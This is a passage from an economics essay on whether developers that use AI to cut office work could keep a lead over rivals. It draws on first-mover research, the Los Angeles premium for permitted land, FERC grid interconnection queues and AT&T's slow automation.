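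Learning from early projects can make a lead last longer. Suppose a firm's cost of managing a building falls by 10% each time it doubles the number it has finished. Two developers each finish 12 buildings a year, but one starts six months earlier. After its first year, the early starter has finished 12 buildings and its rival six, so its management costs are 10% lower. After five years the totals are 60 and 54, and its costs are only 1.6% lower. The gap would persist only if the leader used its lower costs to win more projects than its rival.

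### What happened to earlier pioneers

In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Lieberman and Montgomery described three ways for a pioneer to stay ahead: better technology, control of scarce assets, and customers who would find it hard or expensive to switch. Their 2012 handbook chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, adds network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it.

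Of these, only buying scarce sites before its rivals do gives a developer much protection. Its tenants can leave when the lease ends, and they gain nothing if more people rent from the same landlord. Its AI comes from suppliers that also serve its competitors. A patent on a molecule protects a drug company much more strongly, but rivals can still treat the same disease with a different molecule. For example, Rentosertib and ENV-101, the two lung drugs described earlier, could both reach patients.

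Followers have advantages too, because they can learn from the pioneer's mistakes and sell to customers who already understand the product. Lieberman and Montgomery cite research from 1981 in which imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of the pioneer's cost. They also cite a study of 46 major innovations. Around 1900, competitors took an average of almost 33 years to enter a new market, but for innovations from 1967 to 1986 they took 3.4 years.

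Whether pioneers do better depends on how researchers measure success. Among money market funds, which are low-risk investments, the first firm in a market had an average share of 29.2%, the second 19.2% and the third 5.7%. Another study found that pioneers were more profitable than followers for 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. A history of 36 product categories found that 47% of pioneers failed, compared with 8% of early market leaders, many of which entered after the pioneers.

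Failed pioneers often drop out of the data, so studies can make going first look safer than it is. Lieberman says in UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* that "on balance, first-movers don't do well." The article also describes a study of European mobile phone companies in which the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantage in market share and profit when the third generation arrived. AI companies release new models several times a year, so skill with one generation of models may not protect a firm for long. But if an AI-driven developer stayed more profitable for 12 years, each of its crews could finish almost five 30-month projects in a row before rivals caught up.

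### Assets that take years to build

Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, point out that firms can't buy some of the things they need, such as customers' trust or a reputation for quality, and have to build them up over time. Spending at twice the rate for half as long usually produces less, an effect they call time compression diseconomies. They illustrate it with a joke in which a British lord tells an American that a lawn like his takes five centuries of daily watering, along with good soil and good seed.

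A developer's relations with regulators are probably an asset of this kind. An official who has watched a firm pass inspections for 15 years has good reason to trust its engineers, and an AI-driven newcomer can't acquire that history by running more copies of its software. The newcomer can still build a record faster by working on many projects at once. In the earlier example with 60 projects under way, the AI-driven firm finishes 20 buildings in a year, and its conventional rival takes ten years to finish as many. But a lender or insurer might want to know whether a firm's roofs leak after a decade, and none of the newcomer's buildings would be old enough to show that.

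The time it takes to build a reputation gives established firms an advantage. A conventional developer with a good reputation can buy AI tools this year, but an AI-driven firm without one may need many years to build its own. Dierickx and Cool add that a firm that already has a lot of an asset like reputation often finds it easier to get more.

The main threat to an established firm is a substitute for the assets it has built up. Canon designed copiers that needed less servicing, which made Xerox's large service network much less valuable. Automated plan checks could make a developer's reputation less valuable in the same way, by giving officials a reason to trust drawings from a firm they have never dealt with.

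Later research suggests that speed is often cheaper than this theory implies, at least for physical projects. *Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018) examines 459 oil and gas projects from 1997 to 2010. It estimates that finishing faster would have lowered costs for 88% of them, by an average of $6.3 million for each month saved, and raised costs for the other 12%. An earlier paper, *The right speed and its value* (Pacheco-de-Almeida, Hawk and Yeung, 2015), argues that a project usually has a best speed, which is higher for firms that are better at working fast.

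If construction is similar to oil and gas, an AI-driven firm that manages projects better could be faster and cheaper than its rivals. But the oil and gas results don't measure trust, so established firms may still be right to count on their reputations.

Their local knowledge is less secure. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI can turn what experienced local staff know into data that a head office can copy and use everywhere. They expect this to produce larger firms and more concentrated industries, and find early evidence largely consistent with that. A developer from another state could learn which details a city's reviewers usually reject, without hiring someone who has worked there for 20 years. But a large conventional builder could do this too, and would have more of its own project records to learn from.

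### What developers pay to skip the wait

In Los Angeles, a developer can get a head start by buying land from an owner who already got all the permits for a particular building. This market was worth $353 million in 2024. In *How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?*, Soltas and Gruber (2026) used property listings from 1995 to 2024 to compare price changes on plots that gained permits between listings with price changes on plots that didn't. Having permits raised the price of vacant land by 50%, or $48 per square foot.

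Buyers of this land were 8 to 12 percentage points more likely to finish building within four years than buyers of land without permits, about 35% of whom finished in that time. This estimate is less certain than the price difference because it compares different plots, and the ones with permits may have been easier to build on.

Soltas and Gruber calculate that at a discount rate of 10% a year, developers would pay 27% to 45% extra to avoid the wait and the risk of never finishing. The rest of the 50% premium covers the work and expense of getting permits. On a $1 million plot, avoiding the wait and the risk is worth $270,000 to $450,000. Sellers took a median of three years from buying the land to getting the permits, so that is $7,500 to $12,500 a month.

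At that rate, a six-month lead is worth $45,000 to $75,000, about the same as the $60,000 in the rent example. The AI-driven developer in the earlier comparison saved $200,000 on office work for each building, roughly three to four times as much. In an ordinary housing market, lower costs may therefore matter more than finishing first.

Buying land that already has permits doesn't shorten the whole process, because the seller has waited for them instead. Specialists who buy land to get permits and resell it account for about 70% to 80% of these sales. A conventional developer can match an AI-driven rival's early start by buying from one of them, if it accepts the exact design the city approved. An AI-driven firm that was unusually good at getting permits could also become a specialist and sell to conventional firms.

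A head start is worth less when few projects are profitable. The developer Brandon Donnelly writes in *The hidden cost of regulatory fat* that approved land now carries little or no premium in most cases, because the market doesn't support new construction. He thinks having enough money to wait is more useful. Los Angeles seems to have been an exception, since the premium for approved land there was slightly higher in 2024 than its long-run average.

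### Queues that reward the first to file

Regulators can decide how much a firm gains by filing first. Before a US power plant can connect to the grid, the grid operator must study how it would affect other users. Operators used to study applications one at a time, in the order they arrived, which encouraged developers to file speculative projects to hold a place in line, as the law firm Pierce Atwood explains in *FERC Makes Meaningful Revisions to Interconnection Process with Order No. 2023*. AI that could draft applications in minutes would have made this problem much worse.

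The order, from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), replaced this system with one that the law firm Van Ness Feldman describes as first-ready, first-served. Operators now study all applications from the same 45-day window as a batch. Developers must pay deposits and show that they control the site, and they face penalties if they withdraw, according to JD Supra.

If an operator took two months over each of 20 applications in the old queue, the last developer would have waited 38 months longer than the first. In a batch, filing on the first day of the window brings no advantage over filing on the last, but being ready sooner still helps. If the window opens once a year, a firm with a six-month lead will catch an earlier window about half the time and save a year when it does. On average it saves six months, which is as long as its lead.

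Regulators can also make the order of filing matter again. In July 2025, FERC approved a plan by MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, to review urgently needed power plants faster. Bloomberg Law's *MISO Approved to Expedite Power-Plant Review on Central US Grid* (2025) reports that MISO would study at most 68 projects, no more than ten a quarter, on a first-come, first-served basis. MISO received 47 applications, according to Utility Dive. If all of them had qualified and the limit had stayed at ten, the last study would have started a year after the first, even if the developer had filed only days later. That November, FERC let MISO study more projects, according to Troutman Energy Report's *MISO to Expand Number of Interconnection Requests It Can Study* (2025).

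The Illinois Power Agency's *MISO Expedited Resource Addition Study Request for Stakeholder Feedback* (2026) lists three things an applicant needs: full control of the site, an agreement with a buyer for the power, and written confirmation from the local regulator that the area needs the plant. Drafting the paperwork quickly is therefore not enough, and an established utility is more likely to meet all three conditions. AI would help most when two firms had already met them and were competing to submit the forms first.

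### How quickly conventional firms could copy

The AI itself is easy to buy, because the companies that make the leading models sell them to almost any business. Models that anyone can download are only months behind. Lukic and colleagues estimated that prices fall about tenfold a year, so a firm that waited a year might pay $2,000 for AI work that had cost the pioneer $20,000. It could also see which uses had worked. In the experiment with 515 start-ups, a few hours of workshops about other companies' methods led to much higher revenue, so firms can learn at least some of this quickly.

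Reorganising a large company around the technology may take far longer. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied how the US telephone company AT&T replaced the operators who connected calls by hand. An automatic switch existed by 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last manual exchange in 1978.

AT&T had plenty of money, skilled managers and its own equipment factories. It also had a strong reason to automate its switchboards, which became a bottleneck in large cities because the number of possible connections grew so fast. By the 1920s, operators made up more than half of its workforce. But their work affected nearly everything else the company did, including its prices, billing, equipment and customer service. The rest of the business couldn't have worked with a machine that only connected calls, so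 AT&T had to adapt both the machine and the company.

A developer's project managers may be similarly hard to replace. They answer the lender's questions, settle arguments between contractors and remember why the architect moved a wall. A firm that automated only their scheduling would still need someone to do the rest, and its new schedules might not fit how its contractors worked.

About two-thirds of AT&T's delay came after 1919, when it already had a working system. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute much of this to small rural exchanges, where automatic switching saved too little to justify the cost. This is less of an obstacle for AI, because a small office can rent the same model as a large one and pay only for what it uses. The delay in the 30 years before 1919 is a better warning for AI, although the technology was immature for part of that time.

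AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, so no rival could take its customers while it reorganised. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation encouraged it to invest in equipment, but a conventional developer losing sites to an AI-driven firm would have a more urgent reason to change. The developer could also go out of business before it finished reorganising.

The longer rivals take to copy the leader, the longer it can reinvest what it saves. Suppose the AI-driven developer with 60 projects under way saves $200,000 on each of the 20 buildings it finishes a year. If it puts those savings into new projects and borrows three dollars for every dollar saved, it has $16 million a year to invest. Each additional building a year ties up $7 million, as in the earlier example, so the firm can grow by about 11% a year.

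| Time before rivals copy | Buildings the AI-driven firm finishes per year | Share of a city that completes 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No time | 20 | 20% |
| 5 years | 34 | 34% |
| 10 years | 59 | 59% |

Rivals keep most of the market if they catch up within five years, but if they take ten, the AI-driven firm may come close to a decisive advantage. The firm's actual growth would be slower than this suggests, because projects take three years to finish and outbidding others for sites would push up land prices. The firm would also have to keep its savings as profit instead of cutting its prices.

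### How far prices could fall

A firm could also dominate a market by charging less, even if it never finished a project sooner. Figures from Soltas and Gruber allow a rough estimate of how much less a developer could charge if its office work were free. The median Los Angeles home sold in 2024 went for about 120% more than it cost to build. Architects' and engineers' fees averaged 12.6% of the land's value before it has permits. The table applies these figures, and the 50% premium for permits, to a home that costs $500,000 to build.

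| Part of the price | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | $500,000 | 45% |
| Land without permits | $400,000 | 36% |
| Architects and engineers | $50,000 | 5% |
| Other costs of permitting, including the wait | $150,000 | 14% |
| Price of the home | $1,100,000 | 100% |

Free design work would save about 5% of the price. The construction figure also includes some office work, such as the builder's bidding, purchasing and accounts. If this office work makes up a tenth of construction costs, the total saving rises to $100,000, or 9%. Getting permits six months sooner would add $18,000 to $30,000 to the saving, at the rates developers pay for permitted land, bringing the total to 11% to 12%.

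Buyers in Los Angeles might not see much of this saving, because landowners would probably capture part of it. Prices could fall further where land is cheap. If the same home needed only $50,000 for land and permits and $50,000 for design, it would cost $600,000, and making the office work free would cut that by 17%.

A price cut of that size could take a lot of business from rivals. Suppose two builders start with equal sales and the elasticity between their homes is 5, the lower value used earlier. If one charges 17% less, it gets 71% of their combined sales. If the other then automates half of its office work and passes on the saving, the cheaper builder's share falls to 62%. Once both have automated all their office work, their shares are equal again and buyers keep the saving.
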